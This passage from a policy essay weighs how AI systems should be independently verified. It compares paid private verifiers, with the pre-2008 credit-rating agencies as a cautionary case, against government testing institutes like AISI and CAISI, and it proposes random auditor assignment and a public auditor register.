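The main objection is that companies would choose the most lenient verifier. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the US government recognised a few credit-rating agencies, and banks paid them to rate mortgage investments. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. A government could threaten to withdraw a verifier's licence, but when the risk is a rare disaster, evidence of failure might take years to appear. Protection from lawsuits would make matters worse by weakening one of the few penalties for a bad assessment.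 Assigning verifiers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors, would help.

### Government institutes that test directly

A government can also do the testing itself, as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States do. Their staff can read secret intelligence about attackers, and they aren't paid by the AI companies they test. Government testing makes sense for dangers such as biological weapons, where the test questions could be harmful if they leaked.

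The main objection is that a government's interests can change with its politics. A minister who wants AI companies to invest might prefer a report that attracts little attention, while a minister who dislikes a particular company might prefer one that attracts a lot. Small teams also cannot test every product, and without a legal right of access they depend on invitations. The Commission has that right, but like the others it needs outsiders to check its work. Publishing its methods and letting independent experts rerun a sample of its tests would be a good start.

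These proposals suit different products. A government team with a legal right of access is worth the expense for the few models that could cause a catastrophe. It would be far too slow for thousands of hiring tools, where a public register of auditors with random inspections would do more good. The register could start with little more than each auditor's name, past audits and any ties to vendors. After two or three years of inspections, it could also show how often each auditor had been wrong.
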